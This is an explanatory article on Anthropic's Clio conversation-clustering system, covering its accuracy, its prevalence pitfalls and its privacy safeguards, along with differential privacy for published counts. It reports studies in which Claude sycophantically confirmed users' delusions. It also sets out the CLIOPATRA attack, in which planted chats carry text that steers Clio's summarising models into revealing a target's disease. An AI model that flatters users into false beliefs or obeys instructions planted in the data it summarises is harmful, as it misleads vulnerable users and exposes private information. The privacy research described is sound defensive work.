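When Anthropic uses Clio for research, its employees cannot access the raw conversations, according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*. The company still stores them, so this does not protect users from the provider. Descriptions can also leak details, a risk that privacy researchers at Imperial College London tested in 2026. A separate version for safety work has no minimum group size and no final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace its results to individual accounts.

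### Finding what nobody asked about

Grouping conversations for safety purposes has produced some of the clearest discoveries. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a post announcing the system, describes a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to generate spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a classifier that read them one at a time had nothing to flag, and staff could see the abuse only when the conversations were grouped.

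Tamkin and colleagues also used groups to look for mistakes by Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. Claude rated 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. The team compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, and the groups where the two measures disagreed pointed to possible errors. The classifiers had often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and had wrongly flagged job seekers' CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

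A provider could use the same approach to learn what its suicide classifier flags by mistake. This would show which harmless conversations to check, but not the false positive rate. The concern ratings also came from a language model, so the approach would miss any mistakes that model shared with the classifiers.

This method can miss very rare behaviours entirely. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding, say, a single case of extreme misuse. In their cost estimate, 100,000 conversations form about 1,000 groups, averaging 100 conversations each. A behaviour that occurs in 0.01% of conversations would appear ten times. Ten summaries have little effect on the total squared distance, so k-means would probably put them in a larger group whose title describes the majority. If they did form their own group, the minimum group size might remove it. A behaviour that occurs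 in 0.15% of conversations would appear about 150 times, enough to form one or two groups if the summaries are similar. An analyst who finds no group about delusions therefore can't conclude that no users had them.

### How accurate the groups are

To test the whole system, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 synthetic conversations in 15 languages on 20 broad topics, such as financial planning. Clio grouped the conversations without seeing the topics, and a model then assigned each group to the best-fitting topic. This put 94% of conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a similar set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs. Tamkin and colleagues think Claude's evasiveness explains part of the drop, because it affected the grouping and made the synthetic chats worse. Some of the harmful topics also overlapped.

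An accuracy of 94% works well for common topics but would be far too low for a rare one. Suppose 6% of all conversations are assigned to the wrong one of 20 topics, with the errors spread evenly. Each topic then receives about 0.3% of all conversations by mistake, so a topic with a true share of 0.15% would appear to have about 0.46%. Real errors would cluster among similar topics, so the error for a rare topic could be larger or smaller than this.

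Reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to groups. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there. Reviewers compared 200 summaries with the original conversations and found that 96% were accurate. The main problem was that summaries of long conversations on several subjects sometimes left out some of the user's requests, typically keeping the more harmful ones.

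These results are about topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says that the original tests did not cover questions about Claude's behaviour or the user's emotional state, and that the accuracy figures should not be cited for groups based on such questions. It is easier to tell that Marta's conversation mentions a divorce than to judge whether she depends on Claude.

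In their one test on harm, Tamkin and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.84 between Claude's 1-to-5 concern ratings and human ratings of 200 conversations, half of which Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged. Claude and the reviewers therefore put the conversations in a similar order, but they could still disagree about how many were harmful.

### Why group sizes are poor estimates of prevalence

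Anthropic's 2026 appendix strongly advises outside researchers in that year's pilot against treating groups as precise measurements of how often a behaviour occurs. One reason is that k-means often divides a continuous range of conversations, and two runs on the same data produce different groups.

Suppose that 1,500 out of a million conversations show emotional dependence on the chatbot. One run might group 900 of them with 1,600 conversations from people who are lonely but not dependent, under the title "Seek companionship from AI", and scatter the other 600 among much larger groups about grief, relationships and sleep. A reader who took the companionship group's share as the rate of dependence would get 0.25% instead of 0.15%. Another run might split that group into conversations about missing a partner and conversations about having no friends. Clio also merges some groups that are too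 small to publish, which can put different behaviours under one title.

Each conversation goes into only one group, although Anthropic estimates that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics. Marta's conversation includes both a request for help with a message and remarks about relying on Claude, but it can be counted under only one of these. People often mention distress while asking about something else, so this rule could hide many of the conversations that matter most.

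The wording of a question can lead the model to report problems that don't exist. If a facet is "what did Claude do wrong?", the model will find a fault in every conversation, including those where Claude behaved well. In Anthropic's example, a question about users' attitudes to running could lead the model to decide that somebody who asked for book recommendations dislikes exercise. A question about how users show emotional dependence could also lead it to read a polite "thank you, I'd be lost without you" as a sign of dependence. Anthropic recommends including a "nothing notable" option or using a classifier to select relevant conversations before grouping them.

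Group titles also tend to reflect the most negative interpretation of the conversations. The naming instructions slightly favour titles that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which helps safety staff notice real problems but also produces false alarms. Claude adds to this bias when it describes individual conversations. It can describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice", or agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". If a group contains 60 people who depend on Claude and 240 who just enjoy talking to it, a title about dependence would lead readers to overcount dependent users by a factor of five.

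Some of these errors raise the count and others lower it, and there is no standard correction for them. The Rogan–Gladen formula can correct a classifier's count because the classifier's definition stays fixed while its sensitivity and specificity are measured. A group has no definition until the algorithm forms it, and the next run may not produce a matching group. To estimate prevalence, Anthropic recommends using classifiers with fixed categories, then grouping conversations to explore what each category contains.

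Good questions are still needed. In its August 2026 post about the pilot, Anthropic says that a poorly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations.

### Measuring emotional use

*How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (Anthropic, 2025) had already combined the two methods. It started with about 4.5 million randomly chosen conversations from two weeks in April 2025. One classifier removed those mainly meant to produce content, such as blog posts or stories. Another picked out "affective" conversations, in which people sought relationship advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, or romantic or sexual roleplay. Roleplay counted only if the user had sent at least four messages. This left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the original sample. Companionship and roleplay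 together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic or sexual roleplay less than 0.1%.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes how the team checked the classifiers. In two pilots on WildChat, the public collection of chats, many conversations that seemed emotional were requests for content such as advertisements for coaching businesses, so the team added the filter for content production. Three people then labelled 100 conversations from users who had agreed to share them. Claude agreed with the raters on 93.9% of labels for whether a conversation was content production, and on 84.3% for the type of affective conversation.

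Agreement rates like these can't correct the 2.9% estimate because they don't separate missed cases from false alarms. If the classifiers wrongly included 1% of other conversations, those would make up about a third of that 2.9%.

Anthropic then used Clio to see what the affective conversations were about. People seeking companionship often wrote about persistent loneliness or existential dread. The counselling category included people working through anxiety, but also people producing clinical documents and assessment materials. The classifier's instructions had excluded conversations about counselling as a job, such as writing case summaries, so at least some of the conversations about producing these documents and materials look like false positives. Anthropic also acknowledges that a group of conversations about romantic relationship problems, which the classifier had labelled as roleplay,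 may have come from people asking for advice.

The team also used grouping to look for conversations that its categories had missed. A separate classifier flagged conversations that were emotionally significant to the user, and 86% of these fell into at least one affective category. Groups drawn from the remaining 14% often concerned medical information, dream interpretation and poetry, which Anthropic had meant to exclude. This is reassuring, but neither figure includes emotional conversations that both classifiers missed.

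The study did not follow users over time, so it could not measure emotional dependence. It also left out delusions. A later Anthropic study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, measured sycophancy, Claude's tendency to agree with or praise people too readily, which may contribute to delusions. Its initial sample was one million conversations from March and April 2026. A classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations seeking guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage from Anthropic quoted by the blogger Willison (2026).

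### Measuring disempowerment

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgements or important personal decisions to Claude. They call this "disempowerment potential". The term covers conversations where Claude confirms a delusion, but also those where it gives someone invented information, so it is not a measure of psychosis.

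The team analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious intentions. A larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three covered disempowerment potential, and four covered factors that might increase it, such as emotional attachment or a personal crisis. For conversations with moderate or severe potential, the model also looked for signs that harm had occurred. It then wrote descriptions of the behaviour, which the team grouped with Clio.

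| What the models looked for | Share of conversations | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| User in a severely vulnerable state, such as an acute crisis | about 1 in 300 | 5,000 |
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 270 |

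Sharma and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.045% to 0.052% for the rate of distorted beliefs. This interval accounts for sampling error but not for classification errors. The estimate could also be too low because people who act on a false belief may never mention it to Claude.

To test the rating model, one person assigned 350 severity ratings, an average of 50 per scale. The conversations were in English, came from users who had given feedback, and included extra cases that an initial classifier had rated severe. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the person's. But this measure counts a moderate conversation rated as severe as agreement, even though that mistake would raise the published rate of severe cases. Wrongly rating one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe would produce about two thirds of the reported 0.076%, and 350 ratings are far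 too few to rule out an error rate that low.

Missed cases probably matter less than false positives. The screening model kept almost 90% of conversations that had a moderate or severe rating on any scale. If it missed severe belief distortion equally often, correcting for this would raise the estimate from 0.076% to only about 0.084%. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their results as highly precise.

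The groups made the ratings much easier to interpret, because a rating of "severe reality distortion potential" alone gives little idea of what the conversations were like. In one group, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In another, it supported claims that the user was a prophet or a god.

The groups also exposed an error in the classifier. One scale was meant to find users who treated Claude as an authority over them, but some groups contained users who made Claude call *them* "Master". Sharma and colleagues recognised that the classifier had confused the two. Another group, rated as moderately vulnerable, consisted of extended roleplay about fictional characters in crisis, and it was often unclear whether the users themselves were distressed. A provider could use such findings to rewrite its definitions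 and rerun the classifier.

Sharma and colleagues also used group sizes to estimate how common different patterns were among the conversations they had flagged. For example, a model read 132 group descriptions covering 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, and recorded how Claude had encouraged those beliefs. Flattering agreement was the most common way. But if a description mentions flattery, every conversation in that group counts towards the total, including any in which Claude didn't flatter the user. These estimates therefore have the weaknesses that Anthropic warned about later that year, and deserve less trust than the classifier's overall rates.

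Sharma and colleagues also looked for changes over time. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited period, so they used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, especially after May 2025, but they could not determine why. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or the people who give feedback may have changed. For instance, as Claude made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may have left ratings to complain about them. Personal conversations would then make up a larger share of the sample even if they had not become more common.

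## What group summaries can reveal about individuals

A group's description can reveal something about one of its members even if it contains no names. Suppose the description of Marta's group mentioned a recently divorced nurse who talks to Claude every night. Her colleagues might recognise her and learn that she no longer confides in other people. Clio has several safeguards against this, but none offers a mathematical guarantee. In tests on a copy of the system, researchers bypassed all the automated safeguards by planting fake chats.

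### Safeguards without a guarantee

Three of Clio's four safeguards (the summaries, the group descriptions and the final privacy check) depend on how well language models follow instructions. The fourth is a minimum group size. Tamkin and colleagues explain that formal guarantees such as differential privacy are difficult to apply to free text, so they use several layers of protection and measure how much private information gets through.

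Layers of privacy protection work best when they fail for different reasons. If each of the three model-based steps independently missed one private detail in 100, only one in a million would get past all three. If they all missed the same details, such as combinations of age, job and illness, one in 100 would still get through. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

The minimum group size doesn't depend on a model's judgement, but it protects people only if the other members of the group are real and unconnected. If the minimum is 50 conversations and one person has planted 49, a single genuine conversation is enough to make the group appear in the results. The planter then learns that somebody else's conversation has joined the group. Clio also sets a minimum number of accounts, so planting a group this way takes more work but is still possible.

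### Leaks from ordinary chats

Tamkin and colleagues tested the safeguards on ordinary traffic by having a model rate the privacy of 5,000 conversations from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 meant the text could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries. Almost all the group descriptions scored 5, and none scored below 4.

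This test covered far fewer group descriptions than conversations. At 100 conversations per group, the average in Clio's cost estimate, 5,000 conversations would form about 50 groups. The paper's list of data sets shows 25,000 conversations for the privacy test, which would form about 250 groups. By the rule of three, finding no leaks in 50 descriptions is compatible with a true leak rate as high as 6%, and finding none in 250 is compatible with a rate as high as about 1%. In a study with thousands of groups, even a 1% rate would mean dozens of leaks.

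The result also depends on the model that gave the ratings. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 1,237 descriptions, about half of which they had edited to include fictional private details, such as names and addresses. The model classified 98% correctly. This is good evidence that it detects names and addresses, but weaker evidence that it would detect several ordinary facts that together identify one person.

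Leaks are much more likely if a system quotes its users. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) generated 3,000 synthetic conversations on 24 topics and planted unique strings, such as invented email addresses and phone numbers, in each with a probability of 60%. A program grouped the conversations and described each group by quoting examples. The descriptions exposed at least one planted string in 50 of the 52 groups that contained any (96.2%). But they exposed only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings (2.8%), because each description quoted little of its group's text.

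Mehta then dropped groups of fewer than 25 conversations and deleted text that matched certain patterns, which reduced the leaks to zero. Some of those patterns matched the planted strings, so this was an easy test. Mehta warns that such patterns would miss people identified by a description rather than by an email address or phone number. Mehta didn't test the two defences separately, but pattern matching probably prevented most of the leaks, because a quotation can expose its author in a group of any size.

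The defences reduced the number of published groups from 54 to 32. The 22 missing groups contained only about 7% of the planted strings, so most conversations probably remained in the results. But a researcher looking for rare behaviours would be most interested in the small groups that disappeared. Clio writes new descriptions instead of quoting, so the 96.2% is not an estimate of how often Clio leaks.

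### The privacy test at Imperial College London

In August 2026, Anthropic released groups from studies designed by researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study used about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic hopes to expand this access, so it arranged an outside privacy audit, according to its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). For the audit, the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more, to try to identify users from the groups.

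Anthropic gave the lab a threat model, a document that sets out which attackers and harms a system should guard against. In the version it later published, the attacker is a competent outsider who knows how Clio works and can use public records, social media and the most capable AI models. The attacker succeeds by linking a named person to something they discussed with Claude, or by learning a sensitive fact about them. Exposing a small group, such as a local religious congregation, or revealing a company's unannounced plans also counts as success.

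The Imperial team could not identify anyone, but it linked one group to a popular open-source software project with high confidence because the group's description still contained distinctive phrases from the tool. Anthropic did not count this as a violation, since the link did not identify a person or organisation. A phrase that appears in many people's chats is also more likely to remain after two rounds of summarising than something only one person wrote. Anthropic nevertheless plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially and change how Clio writes descriptions. It will also try the team's linking method on future releases.

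This is better evidence about real data than a test on synthetic chats, because skilled outsiders examined the groups Anthropic was about to publish. However, Anthropic's staff had already reviewed every group by hand and removed or edited some, so the test doesn't show how well Clio's automated safeguards work alone. The published threat model also assumes the attacker has only information a member of the public could reasonably obtain. Marta's former husband would know much more about her and may have more reason to look.

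Anthropic also accepts that readers can sometimes work out a number it has withheld. In its example, a group has 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, so the remaining conversation must show high frustration. Anthropic considers this harmful only if it reveals something about an identifiable person, small group or organisation. If the categories were levels of suicidal intent, the same subtraction would show that one conversation belonged to the most serious category. Someone who knew that a friend's conversation was in the group might then have good reason to suspect that it was the one in that category.

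### Planting chats to expose someone

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) studies an attacker who adds chats to the data and reads the results. The paper came out in March 2026, and NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has since accepted it. The researchers ran a local copy of Clio rather than attacking Anthropic's live system.

Each test mixed one synthetic medical chat, the target, into 1,000 real conversations from WildChat. The target chat gave a person's age, gender, symptoms and a disease from their medical history. The attacker knew the age, the gender and one symptom, and tried to find out which of 47 diseases the person had. To do this, the attacker planted chats similar enough to the target to be likely to be grouped with it. These chats contained text that steered Clio's models towards including medical history in the group's description. Without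 the target, the planted chats fell just short of the minimum group size.

Annamalai and colleagues repeated this for 100 targets and four model families. Even without Clio, a language model given the same facts about each target guessed the disease correctly for 22% of them.

| Models used to run Clio | Target joined the planted chats | Attacker named the right disease, guessing if necessary | Attacker found the right disease in a group description |
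|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 43% | 39% | 17% |
| Gemma 3 | 46% | 44% | 19% |
| LLaMA 3 | 52% | 42% | 20% |
| Qwen 3 | 89% | 81% | 64% |

The 39% for Claude includes lucky guesses the attacker made when no group description helped. The last column is for a more cautious attacker, who answered only when a description from the planted group named a disease. With Claude, this attacker answered for 17 of the 100 targets and was right every time.

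The abstract's claim that the attack works in "up to 65% of cases" appears to refer to the cautious attacker's result with Qwen 3. That attacker named a disease for 65 targets and was right about 64. Anthropic designed Clio's instructions for Claude, so the 17% result with Claude is a better guide to Anthropic's own system than 65%. That test used Claude 3 Haiku, the small model from the original Clio, to write the summaries. A newer model might be better at leaving out details or ignoring planted instructions.

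The attack depends on the first summary mentioning the disease. Claude mentioned it in 49% of the targets' summaries, although it had instructions to leave out personally identifiable information "like names, locations, phone numbers, email addresses, and so on". It is debatable whether that was a mistake, since diseases aren't on the list and a useful summary of a medical question is hard to write without mentioning one. Annamalai and colleagues reply that Clio's designers promised privacy in a much broader sense. They also tested the attack on API keys, which are secret codes that give access to online services, and recovered the key from 56% of 100 template chats. Those chats had asked Claude to reproduce the key exactly, which may have made it more likely to appear in the summary.

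Annamalai and colleagues ran Clio's final check on 163 descriptions from which their attacker had extracted a disease, and it flagged none of them. More than half received the top privacy score, typically because they contained no names and the illnesses were common. Many of these descriptions, taken alone, could fit thousands of people. They were revealing only because the attacker already knew who the target was, and a check based on a single description can't account for what readers already know.

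The attack became much less effective as the data set grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it exposed 26% of targets in a set of 1,000 chats, 8% in 10,000 and 2% in 100,000. Every disease it extracted from the largest set was correct. Guessing from the five symptoms would have been right about 53% of the time, so in roughly half of these cases the attacker would have guessed the disease anyway and gained only certainty. The 2% figure is two people out of 100 targets, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%.

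### Whether it would work on a real study

Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic, which acknowledged the general risk but questioned whether an attacker could exploit it in practice. In the threat model it published in August, Anthropic says it announces the dates of a study's sample only afterwards, so an outsider wouldn't know when to plant chats or what question the researchers were asking. The planted chats would also have to survive random sampling, form a group large enough to publish and get past both automated and human review. Anthropic considers the attack possible but far too difficult for what an attacker would gain.

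In the conference version of their paper, Annamalai and colleagues object that the Imperial audit did not test an attacker who plants chats. They add that giving outside researchers access creates attackers who know more than the public. Anthropic's partners began work in February 2026, and the sampled conversations took place in April and May, so someone at a partner institution could have known the planned questions in advance and told a friend. Anthropic's threat model covers outsiders who plant chats and researchers who design a malicious study, but not a researcher who helps an outsider plant chats.

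They also argue that Clio's privacy depends mainly on how hard it is to insert a very large number of conversations, which malicious actors already do. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in order to train their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a larger campaign, which the company attributes to operators linked to Alibaba. ThePrint reported that this campaign involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

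These campaigns show that a well-funded organisation can generate enough traffic, but they had a different purpose and Anthropic detected them. Thousands of similar chats might also attract attention, since Clio has exposed networks of automated accounts. The pilot excluded traffic from business plans and from the API, the interface for software developers, so planted chats would have had to come from individual accounts.

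Random sampling would force an attacker to plant many more chats. If a study draws 250,000 conversations from 100 million, or one in 400, an attacker would need to plant about 20,000 chats to get 49 into the sample. At the peak rate of the Alibaba campaign, that would take about ten minutes. However, the attacker couldn't control the exact number sampled, and too many would make Marta's chat unlikely to affect the group's description. Clio bases that description on only about 50 of the group's summaries, so if 1,000 planted chats joined Marta's, there would be about a 5% chance that her summary was used.

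Sampling also protects the target directly, and an attacker can't weaken this protection by planting more chats. Annamalai and colleagues always included the target's chat in the data, whereas each of Marta's conversations would have only a one in 400 chance of being selected. If she had 30 similar conversations during the study period, the chance that at least one was selected would be about 7%. At the 2% success rate from the largest test, an attacker would then have roughly a one in 700 chance of exposing her. The real odds could be better or worse, but an attacker targeting one particular person would usually fail.

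A real study also contains many more people who resemble the target. If another divorced nurse's conversation was grouped with the planted chats instead of Marta's, the attacker might attribute that stranger's secrets to Marta. The perfect accuracy in the tests may therefore not hold on a service with millions of users, especially if the attacker knows only a few common facts.

Human review might not help much. Annamalai and colleagues tested a version of the attack that made the published descriptions look innocuous. With Claude, it exposed 25% of targets among 1,000 chats, compared with 26% for the obvious version. The researchers didn't show those descriptions to human reviewers, so it's unclear how many of them Anthropic's staff would have caught.

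Annamalai and colleagues have shown that Clio's automated safeguards can fail when the target and the planted chats are in the same sample, but not that an attacker could arrange this in a real study. Anthropic has good arguments that it would be difficult, but has not published a test of them. It could run one by letting outside testers plant chats on the live service before a study, with invented people as the targets.

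Annamalai and colleagues outline how similar attacks might work on systems at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, but they did not test them. OpenAI's research on how people use ChatGPT relies on fixed categories, so an attacker has no free-text description to manipulate. However, an attacker could exploit its 100-user minimum. If they controlled 99 accounts in a narrow category and knew that only one other person could belong to it, a published count for that category would reveal that the person belonged to it.

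## Adding noise to published counts: differential privacy

The attacker with 99 accounts succeeds because the count is exact, so it reaches 100 and is published only if one more person is counted. Differential privacy adds random noise to the count so that the attacker can't be certain whether that person was included. The noise barely affects the accuracy of a national estimate of a rare behaviour. It reduces accuracy much more when a provider reports on small groups, publishes every week or wants to discover categories that it did not list in advance.

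### What the guarantee means

Take two data sets, x and x′, that are identical except that only one of them includes a particular person's data. A method M for producing published results satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

Adding or removing one person can make a result at most e^ε times as likely, plus a small allowance δ. The smaller ε is, the closer the probabilities with and without that person must be. In *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, the blogger Ted describes the output as "basically the same" however one individual's data change.

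Suppose Marta's former husband suspects that a provider counted her among the users who are emotionally dependent on its chatbot. His odds are the probability that she is in the count divided by the probability that she isn't. If δ is zero, seeing the published count can multiply or divide those odds by at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε = 1. At that ε, a starting probability of 50% could move to anywhere between 27% and 73%, and one of 0.15% could rise to at most 0.41%.

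| ε | Most the odds can change by | Highest a 50% suspicion can rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | a factor of 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | a factor of 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | a factor of 7.4 | 88% |
| 5 | a factor of 148 | 99.3% |
| 21 | a factor of 1.3 billion | practically 100% |

The limits in the table hold even if the attacker knows about every other user or has planted thousands of fake chats. An attacker who knows less will usually learn much less than these limits allow.

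δ covers results that would break the e^ε limit. People often describe it as the probability that something goes wrong, which Ted calls "a bit of a shortcut" in *The privacy loss random variable*. A method that picked one of a million users at random and published all their chats would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = one in a million, because each user would have a one-in-a-million chance of being picked. Nobody would call this private, so δ should be far smaller than one divided by the number of people.

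Differential privacy also doesn't stop people from drawing general conclusions. If a provider published that most people who chat every night are lonely, Marta's former husband might conclude that she is lonely too. He could conclude this even if the data didn't include her.

### One national figure

The simplest way to achieve the guarantee is the Laplace mechanism. The provider counts the users who show a behaviour, draws a random number z and publishes the sum. The number comes from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides:

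density of z = (ε ÷ 2) × e^(−ε|z|).

If the true count is 1,500 with Marta and 1,499 without her, including her moves the peak by one. The heights of the two curves differ by a factor of at most e^ε at every point, so the mechanism satisfies the definition with δ = 0. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 ÷ ε. At ε = 1 this is about 1.4 users, and the noise is no more than three users in either direction 95% of the time.

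Suppose a provider draws a million users at random and finds that 1,500 of them show signs of suicidal planning. The count would vary between such samples with a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.0015 × 0.9985), or about 39 users. Because the variances of independent errors add, the noise raises the total standard error only from 38.70 to 38.73. By comparison, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the classifier's assumed specificity would move the corrected estimate by about 1,100 users.

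The noise would matter even less for a company the size of OpenAI. Rounding a share of 800 million users to the nearest hundredth of a percent can change the implied count by up to 40,000 people. A provider that already publishes rounded national figures could therefore add noise with ε = 1 without any reader noticing. It could also publish the exact distribution of the noise without weakening the privacy guarantee, so that readers could include the noise in the margin of error.

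### A cap on what each person contributes

The calculation works because each user can change the count by at most one. If the provider counts messages instead, one person might account for hundreds, so the provider has to cap the number counted per person and increase the noise in proportion to the cap. With a cap of c messages, the noise has a standard deviation of c × √2 ÷ ε. In papers on differential privacy, the "sensitivity" of a count is the largest change that one person can make to it, which is unrelated to a classifier's sensitivity.

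A low cap reduces the noise but can introduce a larger error by leaving out messages. Suppose 1,400 users send three flagged messages each in a week and another 100 send 50 each, for a total of 9,200. A cap of ten reduces the total to 5,200 and requires noise with a standard deviation of 14. A cap of 50 keeps all 9,200 messages and requires noise with a standard deviation of about 71, which is less than 1% of the total. The higher cap is much better here, but the provider has to choose it without looking at the most active user's messages, because a cap based on them could reveal something about that person.

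The same problem arises when a person can appear in several published counts. For example, some users fell into more than one of OpenAI's three categories of distress. A provider could publish all three counts with a total ε of 1 by adding noise with a standard deviation of 4.2 users to each. Counts by country need less noise for the same total ε if every user belongs to only one country, because each person then affects only one count.

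*DPSQL+* (Matsumoto, Takakura and colleagues, 2026) describes database software from LY Corporation that applies such caps automatically. The software caps each user's rows both before and after dropping small groups. Otherwise, a person's limited allowance could be used up on groups that are dropped, and the published groups would lose that person's data.

### Small groups and weekly releases

In a region or age group with 5,000 users, about 7 or 8 would be expected to show a behaviour with a prevalence of 0.15%. The noise added to this count is the same size as the noise added to a count for a million users, because it depends on ε and the cap, not on the number of people in the group.

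| Users | Expected cases | ε | Standard deviation from sampling | Standard deviation of the noise | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,500 | 1 | 39 | 1.4 | 39 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,500 | 0.1 | 39 | 14 | 41 |
| 5,000 | 7.5 | 1 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 5,000 | 7.5 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 14 | 14 |

At ε = 1, the noise makes the figure for the small group only slightly less accurate, though an estimate based on seven or eight cases is rough even without noise. At ε = 0.1, the noise is nearly twice as large as the expected count, and the published number would be negative about a quarter of the time.

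Replacing negative counts with zero doesn't weaken privacy, but it biases the counts upward. If a provider divided the million users into 200 groups of 5,000 and did this at ε = 0.1, the average published count would be about 10 instead of 7.5, and the groups would add up to almost 2,000 cases instead of 1,500. The provider should publish the negative numbers or a separate national total.

Repeated releases are a bigger problem. If two results use the same people's data, their ε values add up, a property called composition. A provider that published a weekly count of users with ε = 1 would reach a total of 52 over a year, which guarantees practically no privacy. Suppose an attacker knows every other user's status and wants to know whether Marta was in the count all year. He adds up the 52 published counts and subtracts everyone else's contribution. The remainder is the combined noise, plus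 52 if Marta was in every count. Because the weekly noise partly cancels, its combined standard deviation is only about 10, so he could be almost certain of the answer.

To keep the yearly total ε at 1, the provider could use an ε of 1/52 each week. The noise in each count would then have a standard deviation of about 74 users, nearly twice the sampling error for a sample of a million. If a provider ran its classifier on all 800 million users and found 1.2 million cases, the same noise would be less than 0.01% of the count. Large providers can therefore publish national figures every week under a strict yearly limit, but weekly figures for small regions would be too noisy to be useful.

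Adding up the ε values overstates the total privacy loss when there are many releases. More careful accounting allows less noise, especially if the provider uses Gaussian noise (drawn from a bell curve) and accepts a small δ. If the limit for the whole year is ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, which is my own choice, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 30 users to each weekly count would be enough.

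Matsumoto and colleagues chose Gaussian noise for this reason. In their tests, a competing system that used Laplace noise was slightly more accurate for single queries, but theirs could answer more queries before reaching a fixed total privacy loss.

The provider has to keep track of that total. The LY Corporation software checks the remaining allowance before it runs each query, but its record lasts only until the program restarts. A provider that relied on that record alone could exceed its yearly limit without noticing.

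### Protecting a conversation or a person

The definition compares data sets with and without one person's data. Many systems instead compare data sets with and without one conversation or message, which gives a weaker guarantee. If Marta has 30 conversations about her loneliness in a month, a guarantee of ε = 1 per conversation weakens to ε = 30 for Marta. If the count of conversations had noise of about 1.4, anyone who knew the rest of the total could easily detect her 30.

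The choice of unit also changes how ε adds up over time. Each conversation takes place in one week, so 52 weekly counts of conversations, each with an ε of 1, would have a yearly ε of 1 per conversation. A provider could truthfully advertise that figure even though Marta may have new conversations every week, which could bring her total to 52 or more.

OpenAI adds noise to its Signals statistics to protect individual messages. These statistics cover everyday use rather than sensitive behaviours. For the first version, OpenAI set ε = 2 and δ = 1/N, where N is the number of messages sent in the period. One message can affect up to 21 of the published breakdowns, such as topic by month or by US state, and can change each by up to 1.5 because OpenAI weights messages to match the true number sent each day. The combined effect is at most 1.5 × √21, or about 6.87, and OpenAI scales its Gaussian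 noise to this number. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) has since updated the data, so the current settings may differ.

OpenAI also reduces the noise because it samples only a small share, s, of all messages. It calculates the noise using a larger value,

ε′ = ln(1 + (e^ε − 1) ÷ s).

If OpenAI sampled one message in 100,000, ε′ would be about 13.4, and the noise would have a standard deviation of about three messages. Noise of that size would hardly affect the share of messages about writing or cooking. But if Signals had a category for psychosis or mania, with about ten messages in the monthly sample, the noise would be about as large as the variation from sampling.

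The official ε of 2 holds only against someone who doesn't know whether a message was in the sample. For a message known to be in it, ε would be 13.4. In practice, sampling gives most users good protection, because a person who sent 1,000 messages in a month would have only about a 1% chance of having any of them in the sample.

Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a figure is "differentially private" unless the provider also gives ε, δ, the unit protected and the period that ε covers. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a software vendor promising that nobody could ever re-identify a person in a database. NIST published Near, Darais and colleagues' *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025) to help organisations judge such promises.

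### Why unlisted categories disappear

If a provider decides in advance to count users with signs of suicidal planning, it can publish a noisy count however small the true number is, because a published count of three might really be one or five. This is a considerable advantage over the minimum group size of 100 users in *How People Use ChatGPT*.

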